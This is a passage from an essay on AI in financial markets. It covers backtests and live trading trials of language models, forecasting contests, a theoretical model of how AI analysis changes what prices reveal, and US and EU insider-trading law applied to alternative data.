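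They found other problems that would exist even with a model that remembered nothing. One study chose the risk setting that earned the most during the test. Another considered only companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods, a total nobody could have known in advance. When other researchers reproduced one system's trades in five shares over a year, subtracting costs reduced its Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22.

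Researchers can hide company names and other identifying details, but a model may still recognize an episode from the context. Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*, describes a test of this kind by researchers at Tsinghua University, using Chinese shares from January 2024 to April 2026. One model returned 85.3% while the market index returned 36.9%, but another lost 24.2%, so an investor would have needed to know beforehand which model to use.

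Testing a model on a period after its training data ends avoids the memory problem but not the others. QuantPedia's *Do LLM "Crowds" Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) describes a study by Steven Edwards in which a model played 100 investors with different philosophies. Their combined choices returned 29.5% a year, including 9.65 points that standard risk factors did not explain. But 25 of the investors accounted for 88% of the choices, and the model picked almost the same shares when it was given no role. Most of these shares were in large technology companies, which happened to do very well in that period. QuantPedia concludes that the gain did not come from skill at choosing shares.

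### What live tests have found

A model can't have memorized the outcomes of a live test during training, because they haven't happened yet. Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, gave several models $10,000 each in simulated money and let them trade US shares every hour for seven weeks from November 19, 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 lost 1.0% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7%, while the S&P 500 index of large US companies rose about 4.3%. DeepSeek-V3, which had scored lower on general tests of ability, gained 14.2%.

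Jiang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 and Claude followed conventional opinion, sold after a fall and missed the recovery. But seven weeks is too short to rule out luck. If the return of a model with no skill typically differs from the market's by 20 percentage points over a year, it would typically differ by about 7 points over seven weeks. The best of four such models would beat the market by 10 points or more about 30% of the time. Newer models have also replaced all of those tested.

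Other live trials are larger but don't measure skill any better. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts in which language models traded their users' own cryptocurrency for 21 days. According to the paper, most work in this area ranks models by profits over a few hours or days.

Forecasting contests provide a better test because they include many questions. ForecastBench asks about events that have not happened yet, and Epoch AI notes that a model therefore can't have learned the answers in training. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably caught up with people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts came from a single exercise in 2024.

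A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids that objection, because professionals and AI systems forecast the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

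However, matching the best humans is not enough to make money. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance, so a forecaster who also estimates 60% has no reason to trade. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 11, 2026 with the market prices they received. Of those with enough results, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably did better after allowing for the number of forecasters tested.

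That comparison averages over all of a forecaster's market questions, while a trader can bet on only the few where the price looks wrong. Some people say they profit this way. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting one founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and another who was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it at conferences. A strategy that multiplies $35 also may not work with $35 million, because large orders move prices.

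Results from a large fund trading real money are harder to interpret. *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that invests heavily in AI companies, spends about $18 million a year on Anthropic's Claude. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026), so its value must have grown more than fivefold by the end of June. The fund had borrowed to make its bets, so both returns reflect how much risk it took and don't measure how well its AI analyzes companies.

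### What could make an advantage last

Data that nobody else can buy would protect a fund from imitation. In Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*, Amadeo Alentorn of Jupiter Asset Management says his firm has collected data live for 20 years, so it knows exactly what information it had on each past day and can estimate the cost of a trade from its own trading records. This advantage in access came from years of doing the analysis. Alentorn runs an established business and has some interest in describing the barriers as high, but a new firm can't obtain twenty years of its own records.

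Large funds can more easily afford AI analysis, as they could car counts, because the cost need not rise with the size of the fund. An AI bill of $18 million a year would take 18% of a $100 million fund, but only 0.06% of the $30 billion in Jupiter's systematic equities business. If the analysis raised returns by one percentage point, the large fund would earn $300 million from it, while the small one would earn $1 million and lose money after paying the bill. This may help explain why smaller hedge funds had no significant gains from generative AI, although the study traced larger funds' gains partly to their AI specialists.

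AI may be less useful for finding the ideas that a fund then protects. Chris Taylor, a researcher at a quantitative trading firm, told Hedgeweek that AI models are trained on few good examples of research into profitable strategies and many bad ones. Firms that find a good strategy have good reason not to publish it. Taylor finds AI most useful for testing and building on ideas from experienced people. A firm that trained a model on its own unpublished research might do better, and its rivals could not easily copy that advantage.

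A better model could also provide an advantage, but perhaps a short one. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialized forecasting systems. By comparison, AI-driven hedge funds took years to lose their lead. Yet someone who always had the next model six months early would gain a new advantage each time the old one expired.

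The companies that build the models are in that position. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies hold internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The live tests and hedge fund studies don't show anyone trading with such a model, but they are poorly suited to detect it because Jiang and colleagues tested public models and Chen, Sialm and Xu's data end in 2024. A trader with an unreleased model would also have good reason to keep it secret, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the profits came from the model, skill or luck.

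## Do prices reveal more as AI analysts spread?

An investor who trades on a better analysis moves the price toward the value that analysis supports. Anyone can look up the price, so others get some benefit from analysis they didn't do. The usual defense of unequal analysis is therefore that skilled investors profit but leave the market better informed. The parking-lot studies gave this defense limited support, since share prices began to reflect the car counts earlier only after about three years. Those counts were new data, however, while AI analysts often work on records that are already public, so it is less clear what their trades add.

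*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) compares two investors. One visits a supplier and discovers unexpectedly strong, unpublished orders. The other uses AI to find a pattern in public reports. Both may profit and move the price, but only the visitor has added a fact that wasn't already public. Shimao argues that as AI spreads, prices can come to reflect more analysis of public records and fewer new facts.

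### New facts and shared analysis

In Shimao's model, all investors see the same public record of past prices, payouts and economic indicators. Each also has a rough private estimate of the conditions that will determine an asset's payoff. Investors differ in computing capacity, which limits how much of the record their programs can use. Each investor forecasts the payoff from the record, the private estimate and the asset's price, and buys more when the forecast is higher and less uncertain. The price settles where these orders match the supply, which is partly random.

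Suppose the payoff depends on a sum, m + e. An advanced program can work out m from the public record, but a simple one can't. Nobody can find e in the record, though each private clue is a noisy reading of the whole sum. The price then moves with

B·m + A·e − random supply

where B and A measure how strongly investors' orders respond to each part. An observer with an advanced program already knows m, subtracts it, and learns only about e. An observer with a simple program learns about the whole sum. For this less capable observer,

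information from the price = new facts + shared analysis of public data

A price can reveal both new facts and conclusions that other investors drew from records the observer also had but could not fully process. Someone with an advanced program would learn only the new facts from it. If the price reveals more of these conclusions but fewer new facts, it can become more useful to people with simple programs and less useful to people with advanced ones.

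### Why a better forecast can hide a new fact

An investor's response to a clue is the number of extra shares she wants when the clue improves by one unit. It equals the weight she gives the clue in her forecast, divided by the product of her risk aversion and her remaining uncertainty. A better program lowers the weight because it leaves less for the clue to explain. It also reduces her uncertainty, which encourages her to trade more on everything she knows, including the clue.

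In Shimao's example, an upgrade removes three-quarters of an investor's uncertainty about underlying conditions. The weight she gives the clue falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and her remaining uncertainty about the payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.2. With caution set to 1, her response to the clue drops from a third of a share to a sixth. The uncertainty falls proportionally less than the weight because part of the payoff is pure chance, which no analysis removes. Without the chance component, both would fall by the same proportion and her response would not change.

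If every investor did this, private clues would affect total orders half as much, while random supply would add as much noise as before. Shimao proves that upgrades weaken the trace of private clues when the improved programs first trade. The proof assumes that the clues concern the conditions that drive the payoff, and that each program forecasts as well as its capacity allows.

### What happens as more investors upgrade

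For a market with the payoff m + e, Shimao also proves that the first few upgrades reduce the new facts in the price, increase the information that a less capable observer gets from it, and reduce the benefit of upgrading. The proof covers only adoption close to zero, so Shimao calculated the effects of wider adoption in a more elaborate market, where 55% of investors switch from programs that use only the latest economic indicators to programs that also use the three previous periods of public data, and the other 45% never upgrade. The table gives the results in bits, the unit used earlier to measure how few facts identify a person.

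| | Before upgrades | After upgrades and retraining | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information a less capable observer gains from the price | 0.515 bits | 0.698 bits | +36% |
| Part that is new facts | 0.257 bits | 0.223 bits | −13% |
| Part that is shared analysis | 0.258 bits | 0.475 bits | +84% |
| Benefit of upgrading, in the model's units of money | 0.0233 | 0.0102 | −56% |

New facts make up half of what the less capable observer learns from the price before AI spread, and a third afterward. After seeing the price, this observer is 22% less uncertain than before AI spread, while an observer with an advanced program is about 5% more uncertain, so the gap between them narrows.

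Investors who never upgraded account for much of the information lost from prices. When the advanced programs first trade, the precision with which the price reflects private clues falls by 8%. When everyone then retrains on the new prices, the total loss reaches 16%. Because the price has become a better guide for investors with simple programs, they learn to rely on it more and on their own clues less. If only the upgraded investors retrain, precision hardly changes.

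Shimao repeated the calculation for 180 variants of this market, and each of the three effects went in the same direction in all 147 variants that passed a stability check. In a separate simulation, neural networks learned from limited data and traded with one another. As the stronger networks spread, the forecast improvement from seeing the price grew by 12.4% for a less capable observer and shrank by 6.8% for a more capable one. The benefit of upgrading fell by 44%. These are averages from only three training runs. The changes went in the same direction in all three, but some of the networks' behavior was still drifting when the simulation ended.

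### Tests on real earnings

In the model, a price is most useful to people who have analyzed the least. Shimao tested this on 58,807 forecasts of US companies' quarterly earnings from 2018 to 2025. A simple statistical model used 14 facts about each company, and a richer one used 54, including a longer history. Adding the latest share price, the company's market value and its return over the past month reduced the simple model's average squared error by 0.60% and the richer model's by 0.14%.

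The direction fits the theory, but the effect is small. The three market figures closed only about 15% of the gap between the two models, and the simple model with the price still did worse than the richer model without the price. A person who relied on the price would have gained little of the benefit of the better analysis. The data also don't record which investors used AI or what private information they had, so the test can't show whether prices reflect fewer new facts as AI has spread.

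Shimao also found that when the companies announced their earnings, share prices responded strongly to the part of the news that the richer model had failed to predict. They responded less than a third as strongly to the part that its additional analysis of older public data had predicted. Investors may already have traded on that part, or it may have mattered less to the companies' value.

In a further experiment, two language models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, received anonymous accounts for 50 past company-quarters and an invented research note that predicted either good or bad earnings. If the newer model gets more from public records, it should change its forecast less when the note changes. With the company's past share returns included, it changed its forecast about 6% less than GPT-5.2. But both models relied on the note more with the returns than without them, although the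 model-building argument would suggest they should rely on it less. In an earlier trial, most of the difference between the models remained when Shimao substituted another company's returns, which could not have been very informative about the right company. The experiment shows that the models treat a clue differently, but it provides little evidence about whether better analysis is the reason.

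### Next year's earnings or the year after that

Shimao distinguishes between public and private information, but the time horizon of the information in prices may also change. In *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment*, Huang and You looked for something like the "horizon effect" among fund managers who use AI. The horizon effect is the shift toward short-term forecasting that Dessaint and colleagues had found among stock analysts.

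They expected this result for two reasons. A program needs many examples to learn from, and ten years of quarterly data contain fewer than 30 usable examples of a forecast three years ahead. Short-term forecasts also pay off sooner, leaving less time for something unexpected to happen. A manager whose tools improve mainly at short-term forecasting would therefore spend more time on it.

Huang and You studied 3,642 US share funds from 2010 to 2023. They used a language model to identify managers with AI training or experience from their biographies, and checked its judgments by hand. They counted a fund as AI-driven from the quarter it first had such a manager. By 2023 there were 172 such funds, managing about $2.2 trillion.

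The researchers then measured how well each fund's trades anticipated changes in companies' earnings. By their formula, when an AI-driven fund put an extra 1% of its portfolio into a company, the company's earnings over the next year rose by about 0.5% of its assets more than after a similar purchase by another fund. Two years after that, the change in earnings was about 0.1% of assets worse for the AI-driven funds' purchases. The pattern held when the researchers matched each AI-driven fund with a similar one that had not hired an AI expert, and when they looked only at shares that a fund had held both before and after the hire.

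Prices changed in the same way. Huang and You compared two groups of similar companies. In the first, an existing shareholder with at least 1% of the shares became an AI-driven fund, while companies in the second had no such shareholder. Afterward, share prices in the first group became a better guide to the next year's earnings and a worse guide to earnings in the third year. It is surprising that one fund with a small stake could have this effect. Other investors in the same companies may have adopted AI at about the same time, although the two groups had followed similar trends before.

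Most of this period came before ChatGPT. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found that trading with generative AI made prices more informative in the long run, which seems to contradict Huang and You. They used ChatGPT outages to identify the effect. Trading on the New York Stock Exchange fell by about 6% during eight major outages in 2023, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng works. Chatbots may help with long-term questions in a way earlier AI did not, because they can read a company's description of its strategy as easily as its accounts. *Generative AI and Asset Management* also found that hedge funds' use of generative AI made prices more efficient, but increased information asymmetry at first.

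### Analysts with time to spare

In Shimao's model, investors can't improve their private clues, but real people can, and AI may give them time to do so. In *Beyond Automation*, Shanthikumar and Yoo studied sell-side analysts, who work for banks and brokers and forecast earnings for investors. At banks that invested in AI, analysts published forecasts sooner after companies filed their annual reports, especially once the filings were in a format that software could read easily. Their forecasts were also better and bolder, particularly where private information mattered more and was easier to get. They began to follow new companies and industries, and took part in more earnings calls. The launch of an AI research assistant at Morgan Stanley had similar effects.

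In Shimao's example, the upgraded investor responded half as strongly to a clue. By the model's formula, she would return to her original response only if the clue became two and a half times as precise, a 60% drop in the variance of its error. That is a large improvement for someone who already follows a company closely. Such an improvement may be easier at companies that analysts had previously ignored, where even a rough estimate is new.

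Not every analyst responds this way. Grennan and Michaely (2021) found that analysts covering companies more exposed to big data put more effort into soft skills, but also shifted their coverage away from those companies, and some left the profession. Highly accurate analysts were more likely than others to leave, and they took jobs outside research. Competition from outside AI tools also made analysts' research less novel and reduced their pay. Banks that invest in AI may also attract ambitious analysts, so Shanthikumar and Yoo's results could partly reflect who works there rather than the effect of AI.

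### What a small investor gets

The defense of unequal analysis is right that a small investor who buys shares and keeps them gains if the price is closer to what the shares are worth, even without understanding why. But the less capable observer in Shimao's model also knows how prices have related to payoffs in the past and uses this to adjust their own forecast. Few people do this, and people who trade often may still lose before the price adjusts, as with the car counts.

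Some small investors evidently use AI too, since *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) estimates that individuals' trading volume falls by 5.6% during ChatGPT outages. Whether AI makes them better informed may depend on where they get their ideas. Lin Peng and co-authors compared AI-written posts from 2022 to 2024 on Seeking Alpha, an investment site that selects what it publishes, with those on r/WallStreetBets, an unmoderated Reddit forum. The Seeking Alpha posts helped prices reflect information, while the r/WallStreetBets posts encouraged trading that had little to do with information.

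### What a company learns from its own share price

Managers already know their own company's figures, so they learn from the share price only what outsiders have discovered, such as a supplier's troubles or customers' interest in a competitor's product. They are therefore like the advanced observer in Shimao's model, for whom the price becomes less informative as AI spreads. A lender who knows little about the company may find the same price more useful than before.

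Huang and You found that companies did rely less on their share price. They used Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of the assets on its books. Companies usually invest more when Q is high. After one of a company's shareholders became an AI-driven fund, an increase of one in Q raised the company's spending on research and equipment by less than at similar companies, and the difference was 0.9% of the company's assets. Investors' trading therefore gave managers less guidance than before, but the researchers point out that investment may not have worsened, because managers may have turned to other sources of information.

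### Does competition remove the advantage?

In Shimao's model, competition shrinks the advantage but doesn't remove it. An upgrade brings in 0.0233 at the start, but only 0.0102 once 55% of investors have upgraded. If it costs 0.015, it is worth buying at the start but not at that later point. If it costs 0.005, it is worth buying throughout, and investors who can't afford it stay behind. The model applies Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning about costly information to computing power. It also fits the declining returns of AI-driven hedge funds, though those could have declined for other reasons.

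Ellis, Piccione and Zhang (2026), in *Equilibrium Information Aggregation under Machine Learning*, prove a stronger result for traders who all use one particular algorithm. In an older model by Martin Hellwig, traders use all their information correctly, and the price comes close to revealing everything they know as random supply shrinks. Ellis and colleagues replace this perfect reasoning with an algorithm from 1968 that keeps only the strongest links between pairs of quantities. For a trader with one private signal, the quantities are the signal, the price and the asset's true value, and the algorithm keeps the two strongest correlations among them and drops the weakest.

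The market can balance only if the price is uninformative enough for some traders to keep using their private signals, however small the random supply becomes. If the price revealed nearly everything, it would be so closely related to both the signal and the true value that the algorithm would drop the direct link between those two. Every trader would then look only at the price, and the price could not contain signals that nobody traded on. Traders who start out identical can end up with different models of the same market.

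Ellis and colleagues conclude that traders with sophisticated algorithms keep an advantage despite competition. The traders in their model use a much simpler method than a modern neural network, which could use the signal and the price together. The researchers chose this method because it let them solve the market exactly, and nobody has shown that the advantage would also survive competition if traders used more powerful programs.

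## When is it legal to trade on conclusions assembled from small facts?

In the United States, investors can usually trade on conclusions their programs draw from public records, even if the people on the other side of the trade could not have reached them. US law does not generally require traders to have equal information. It treats insider trading as a kind of fraud, so a trade's legality depends mainly on how the trader got the information and whether anyone broke a duty or promise along the way.

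### What makes a trade illegal

The main prohibition is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, adopted in 1942. It forbids deception in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. A trade on inside information breaks the rule only if the information is material and nonpublic, and somebody breached a duty by using it or passing it on.

The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) takes its definition of *material nonpublic information* from court decisions. Information is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell, and nonpublic if nobody has released it in a way that makes it available to investors generally.

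The duty is harder to define. Company officers and directors owe one to their shareholders, and so do the company's lawyers and accountants while they work for it. A stranger usually owes shareholders no such duty. Vincent Chiarella worked for a New York printer that handled takeover documents in the 1970s. The printer's clients left out the names of the companies until the final night, but he deduced them from other details, bought shares in the targets and made about $30,000. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1980 because he had no relationship of trust with the people who sold him the shares.

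The Court left open whether Chiarella had cheated the printer's clients, who had trusted the firm with their plans. In another case in 1997, it accepted the *misappropriation theory*, under which a person commits fraud by secretly trading on information in breach of a duty to its source. Chiarella would probably lose today, even though he inferred the target companies' names from fragments.

### What managers may tell analysts

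Under the mosaic theory in securities law, an analyst may combine public facts with immaterial nonpublic ones and trade on the conclusion, even if the conclusion is material. The theory developed from disputes about what company managers could tell analysts in private.

One of these disputes involved Bausch & Lomb, which made soft contact lenses. Its share price was falling in March 1972 when its chairman, Daniel Schuman, met several analysts. He told them that lens sales seemed to have leveled off and that two new products would not be ready that quarter. The SEC sued, arguing that these facts were material. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York disagreed in *Securities and Exchange Com'n v. Bausch & Lomb, Inc* (1976). The press had already reported the lenses' problems, and the company had expected the two products to bring in only about $1 million in a quarter with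 sales of $43 million.

The analysts' reactions supported the judge's conclusion. One kept his "buy" recommendation, and his firm bought 850 shares. Two partners at another firm left the same meeting disagreeing about whether to sell all of their 72,000 shares or only a third. If the facts had been plainly important, these professionals would probably have drawn more similar conclusions.

Schuman did make one material disclosure. After hearing a rumor that he had leaked an earnings forecast of 60 cents a share, he phoned an analyst to correct it and ended up giving the company's real range, 65 to 75 cents. The judge still refused to issue an order against future violations, because he thought Schuman was an honest man who would not repeat the mistake. The Second Circuit upheld his decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Bausch & Lomb Incorporated* (1977). Four days after the trial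 court's ruling, the law firm Wachtell Lipton had told its clients in *Discussions With Securities Analysts* (1976) that the case approved the "mosaic" theory.

The Second Circuit's *Elkind v. Liggett & Myers, Inc.* (1980) shows that legality can depend on whether an analyst works out a conclusion or hears it from the company. Liggett, a tobacco company, was about to report poor results in July 1972. On July 10 a spokesman confirmed to an analyst, Peter Barry, that sales of the company's Scotch whisky and dog food were suffering for reasons most analysts already knew. He added that a preliminary earnings statement would come out in about a week. Barry had never known Liggett to issue one, so he deduced that the figures would be low. He was right, but the court held that the spokesman had disclosed nothing material.

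A week later another analyst, Robert Cummins, asked Liggett's chief financial officer whether there was a good possibility that earnings would be down. The officer said yes and asked him to keep it confidential. The court held that this information was material, though with considerable doubt, partly because Cummins had wired his firm much the same message as Barry, who had reached that conclusion without hearing it from an insider.

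### Equal information and fair disclosure

In *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an SEC argument that amounted to requiring anyone who knowingly receives inside information to publish it or refrain from trading. In 1973 a former officer of Equity Funding, an insurance company, told the analyst Raymond Dirks that the company had greatly overstated its assets. Dirks investigated and discussed the fraud with clients, and five investment advisers sold more than $16 million of the company's securities before the public found out. The SEC censured Dirks.

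The Court held that a person who receives a tip takes on a duty only if the insider breached one by disclosing the information and the recipient knows or should know of the breach. An insider breaches the duty by disclosing for personal benefit, such as money, a favor in return or a gift to a friend. Dirks' sources wanted to expose a fraud, so neither they nor he had broken the rule. The Court feared that the SEC's approach would discourage analysts from questioning companies. But it noted that Dirks' discovery needed no analysis, so the decision rests on duty rather than the mosaic theory.

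The SEC noted that many people thought the decision protected managers who gave favored analysts advance warning of earnings, since the managers often got no obvious personal benefit. In 2000 the SEC closed much of this gap with Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"). A company that deliberately gives material nonpublic information to market professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, must release it to everyone at the same time. After an accidental disclosure, the company has 24 hours or until the next day's trading begins in New York, whichever is later. The rule applies to companies rather than analysts, and investors can't sue under it.

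The SEC kept the mosaic theory, so a company may give an analyst an immaterial fact even if, unknown to the company, that fact completes a material picture. But the company may not disclose a material fact by breaking it into harmless-looking pieces. Privately telling an analyst that earnings will match forecasts would probably break the rule too. The SEC objected to advantages that came from access to insiders, not to those that came from skill or hard work.

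### One forbidden piece

Raj Rajaratnam, who founded the hedge fund firm Galleon Group, used the mosaic theory as a defense at his trial in 2011. His lawyers argued that his trades came from thorough research and public information. Prosecutors played recordings of his phone calls, including one in which he said a Goldman Sachs board member had told him the bank would lose $2 a share, when analysts were expecting a profit. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts, and the judge sentenced him to 11 years in prison.

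Galleon did employ analysts who did real research, so the defense had some basis. It failed because the theory covers nonpublic facts only if they are immaterial, and a bank's unannounced loss is material on its own. The judge had also told the jury that it could convict if inside information was a factor, however small, in the decision to trade. The appeals court upheld that instruction in 2013, so lawful research does not excuse a trade that also relies on inside information. Under another rule the SEC adopted in 2000, being aware of the inside information when trading is generally enough for liability.

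If a fund's AI analyst reads thousands of documents a day and one is a leaked forecast, the fund may find it hard to show that the forecast played no part in a trade. It is also unclear whether the fund is "aware" of a document that its program has read but no employee has seen.

### Data that came with a promise

Sellers of alternative data can break promises on a large scale. App Annie offered companies a free service for tracking their mobile apps and in return collected their confidential download and revenue figures, which it promised to use only in pooled, anonymous form. It then sold estimates of apps' performance to other customers, including more than 100 trading firms, and told these customers that the estimates came from a statistical model and that the companies had consented to this use of their data.

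The SEC's *In the Matter of App Annie Inc. and Bertrand Schmitt* (2021) describes how, between 2014 and 2018, engineers in Beijing looked at the real figures and altered some of the model's estimates by hand when they were too far off. In 2017 the company automated part of this with a step called "error-halving", which cut the difference in half whenever an estimate missed the real figure by more than a set percentage. If an app had 1 million downloads and the model estimated 1.4 million, subscribers would see 1.2 million. The chief data scientist refused to help because the method had no basis in data science.

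App Annie misled both the companies that supplied the data and the trading firms that bought the estimates. The SEC based the violation on what App Annie told the trading firms, because those firms were buying and selling securities. App Annie paid $10 million and its former chief executive, Bertrand Schmitt, paid $300,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action against a seller of alternative data (SEC, 2021).

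Neudata's *SEC breaks new ground in settlement with alternative data provider, App Annie* points out that the order does not suggest the trading firms did anything wrong. They had asked about consent and received false answers. A firm that knew the answers were false would be in a weaker position. The settlement also left some doubt about how far the SEC's authority over data sellers extends, and Patterson Belknap's *SEC Reaches Settlement with App Annie* reports that the commissioners appeared divided on that question. Even before the settlement, in 2020, SEC examiners listed investment advisers' use of alternative data among their priorities for the first time, according to Gibson Dunn (2021).

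*SEC v. Panuwat* concerns which companies' shares an insider's duty covers. Matthew Panuwat was an executive at the drug company Medivation when he learned in 2016 that Pfizer was about to buy it. He then bought options on Incyte, another mid-sized cancer drug company, whose share price rose when the deal became public. The SEC called this "shadow trading". The trial court reasoned that the news about Medivation was also material to Incyte because the two companies belonged to the same small part of the industry (The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider "Shadow" Theory of Insider Trading*).

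A jury found Panuwat liable in 2024, and the judge fined him $321,000, which was three times his profits according to *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty* (Baker and Erroll, 2024). Three judges heard his appeal on June 11, 2026, and Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that they criticized both sides. Medivation's policy barred employees from using its secrets to trade in "another publicly traded company", followed by a list that included competitors and partners. Panuwat argues that the list was complete and did not cover Incyte. One judge seemed to agree, while another suggested that the verdict would stand if any evidence showed that the companies competed. Akin Gump thinks the most Panuwat is likely to win is a new trial. Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*, a running list of news on the case,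 showed no ruling by mid-August 2026.

Panuwat's inference was simple, since investors often bid up shares of similar companies after a takeover. An AI analyst could find many less obvious links, such as which suppliers gain when a particular factory closes. If the verdict stands, employees who use such a tool to analyze their employer's secrets could be liable for trades in companies their employer has never dealt with. An outsider who found the same links in lawfully obtained data would not face that liability.

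### A retailer's sales before the report

Suppose a data vendor sells records of card payments by two million people. A retailer's revenue was $1 billion in the same quarter last year, and analysts expect $1.02 billion this quarter. The vendor's data show payments to the retailer down 5% from a year earlier, and in past quarters the change in these payments has usually been within one percentage point of the retailer's actual revenue growth. A hedge fund therefore predicts revenue of about $950 million and sells the shares short before the earnings report.

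A single $40 payment is nonpublic but plainly immaterial. The prediction of a 7% shortfall is probably material, because courts consider both how likely an event is and how much it would matter, and a shortfall that large would matter to most investors. The prediction might not be material if the measure behind it were often wrong by seven points.

It is less clear whether the prediction is public. Any investor can buy the data, but few can afford it, and the SEC's definition refers to investors generally, so the fund would be unwise to rely on the argument that the prediction is public. It has a better defense if the cardholders agreed to the sale of their data and the vendor kept its promises. In that case nobody was deceived, and because the fund owes no duty to the retailer's shareholders, it may trade even if the prediction is material and nonpublic.

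Small changes to the facts lead to different results.

| What changes | Who is deceived or betrayed | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | The fund may trade |
| The app that collected the payments had promised never to sell them | The cardholders, and the fund if the vendor told it they had consented | The vendor is at risk, and so is the fund if it knew |
| The retailer's payment processor secretly sells its complete sales figures | The retailer | Illegal if the fund knew or should have known |
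| The retailer's finance chief privately tells the fund that its estimate is about right | Perhaps the shareholders, if the finance chief gained from it | The retailer breaks Regulation FD; the fund is liable if it knew of a breach of duty |
| A fund employee secretly trades on the prediction for herself | The fund | Illegal for the employee |

The case of the broken promise to cardholders is the least certain. A court might decide that deceiving them about their privacy had too little to do with the sale of the retailer's shares to count as securities fraud. App Annie is not a direct precedent, because the SEC could bring a simpler case based on the company's false statements to the trading firms.

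The mosaic theory matters little in this example. A fund that buys raw payment data assembles the mosaic itself, but a fund that buys a finished revenue estimate is buying a single fact that is probably material, and only the absence of a breach of duty protects the fund. Many vendors now sell finished estimates, so for their customers the origin of the data matters more than how the pieces were combined.

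### When a better reader makes a fact valuable

The SEC defined materiality by what a reasonable investor would consider important. But a fact's importance depends on what the investor already knows. By the earlier arithmetic for weak clues, a clue that raises one investor's confidence in a conclusion from 1% to 1.5% would raise another's from 56% to about 66%. So if a finance chief mentions the same detail to two people, it may give only one of them a reason to trade.

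Under Regulation FD, a finance chief may give an analyst a small fact that fills a gap in the analyst's research, because the test is whether that fact would matter to an ordinary investor. The SEC wrote in 2000 that it did not want to discourage analysts who found meaning in such facts through "persistence, knowledge, and insight". It had in mind people who followed a few companies closely. An AI analyst can follow thousands and work out beforehand which harmless question would fill the most useful gap.

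If ordinary investors use AI too, the standard for materiality may change, but it is hard to say whether more or fewer facts would qualify. More facts could become material because an investor with a chatbot can see what a delayed product or an unusual earnings date implies. Managers would then have to say less in private. Other facts could become less material because investors had already used AI to reach the same conclusion from public records, so a manager's confirmation would add little. The Bausch & Lomb court used similar reasoning when it dismissed the slowdown in lens sales as common knowledge among investors. In Liggett's case, the court also considered what analysts already knew, although the test refers to a reasonable shareholder, who may know much less.

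Companies could also lose some of their protection if they use AI models to check what investors could infer from their prepared answers. The SEC's exception covers a company that does not know that its remark completes a mosaic, and liability for a deliberate disclosure requires knowledge or recklessness. A company that ran such a check would learn which answers were risky, so it might be legally safer never to check, which is a bad incentive.

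The SEC has not settled this question through rules on AI. In 2023 it proposed rules on how brokers and advisers use predictive analytics, but these dealt with conflicts of interest, and it withdrew them in June 2025.

### The European rule

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, depends much less on duty. It defines inside information as precise, nonpublic information that relates directly or indirectly to a company or its securities and would probably significantly affect their price if it became public. Anyone who holds such information, and knows or ought to know that it is inside information, may not trade on it, whether or not the source broke a promise. Britain kept a version of the regulation after leaving the EU.

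Several of the American cases might have been decided differently under this rule. Dirks' clients would probably have had to hold their shares until the fraud became public. The legality of Panuwat's trade would have depended on whether the takeover was likely to move Incyte's share price significantly, and the wording of Medivation's policy would have mattered little.

The European regulation does protect research. Its preamble states that estimates based on publicly available data should not in themselves count as inside information. This clearly covers an AI analyst that reads company filings. Whether it covers the hedge fund with card payments is less clear, because the public can't see those payments, even if investors can buy them. If the fund's prediction is precise and likely to move the price, it can't defend itself simply by showing that nobody was deceived. It would have to argue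 that data on open sale is public, or that its estimate is too uncertain to count as inside information.

The preamble adds an exception that could affect data vendors. Research may become inside information if the market routinely expects its publication and that publication helps set prices. Suppose investors wait each month for a vendor's estimate of retail sales. An employee who traded an hour before its release could be using inside information, even if every figure behind the estimate came from public sources. So might a client who paid to see the estimate early and traded on it.

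## What happens when sellers and insurers can predict their customers?

A shop or an insurer can use its predictions on the people they describe, whereas an investor who predicts a retailer's sales trades with strangers. Economists long assumed that customers had the better information when dealing with sellers and insurers. In the textbook account of insurance, people know their own health and habits, and the insurer worries about adverse selection, in which those who expect large losses buy the most coverage. An insurer with records on millions of people may now understand a customer's risk better than the customer does.

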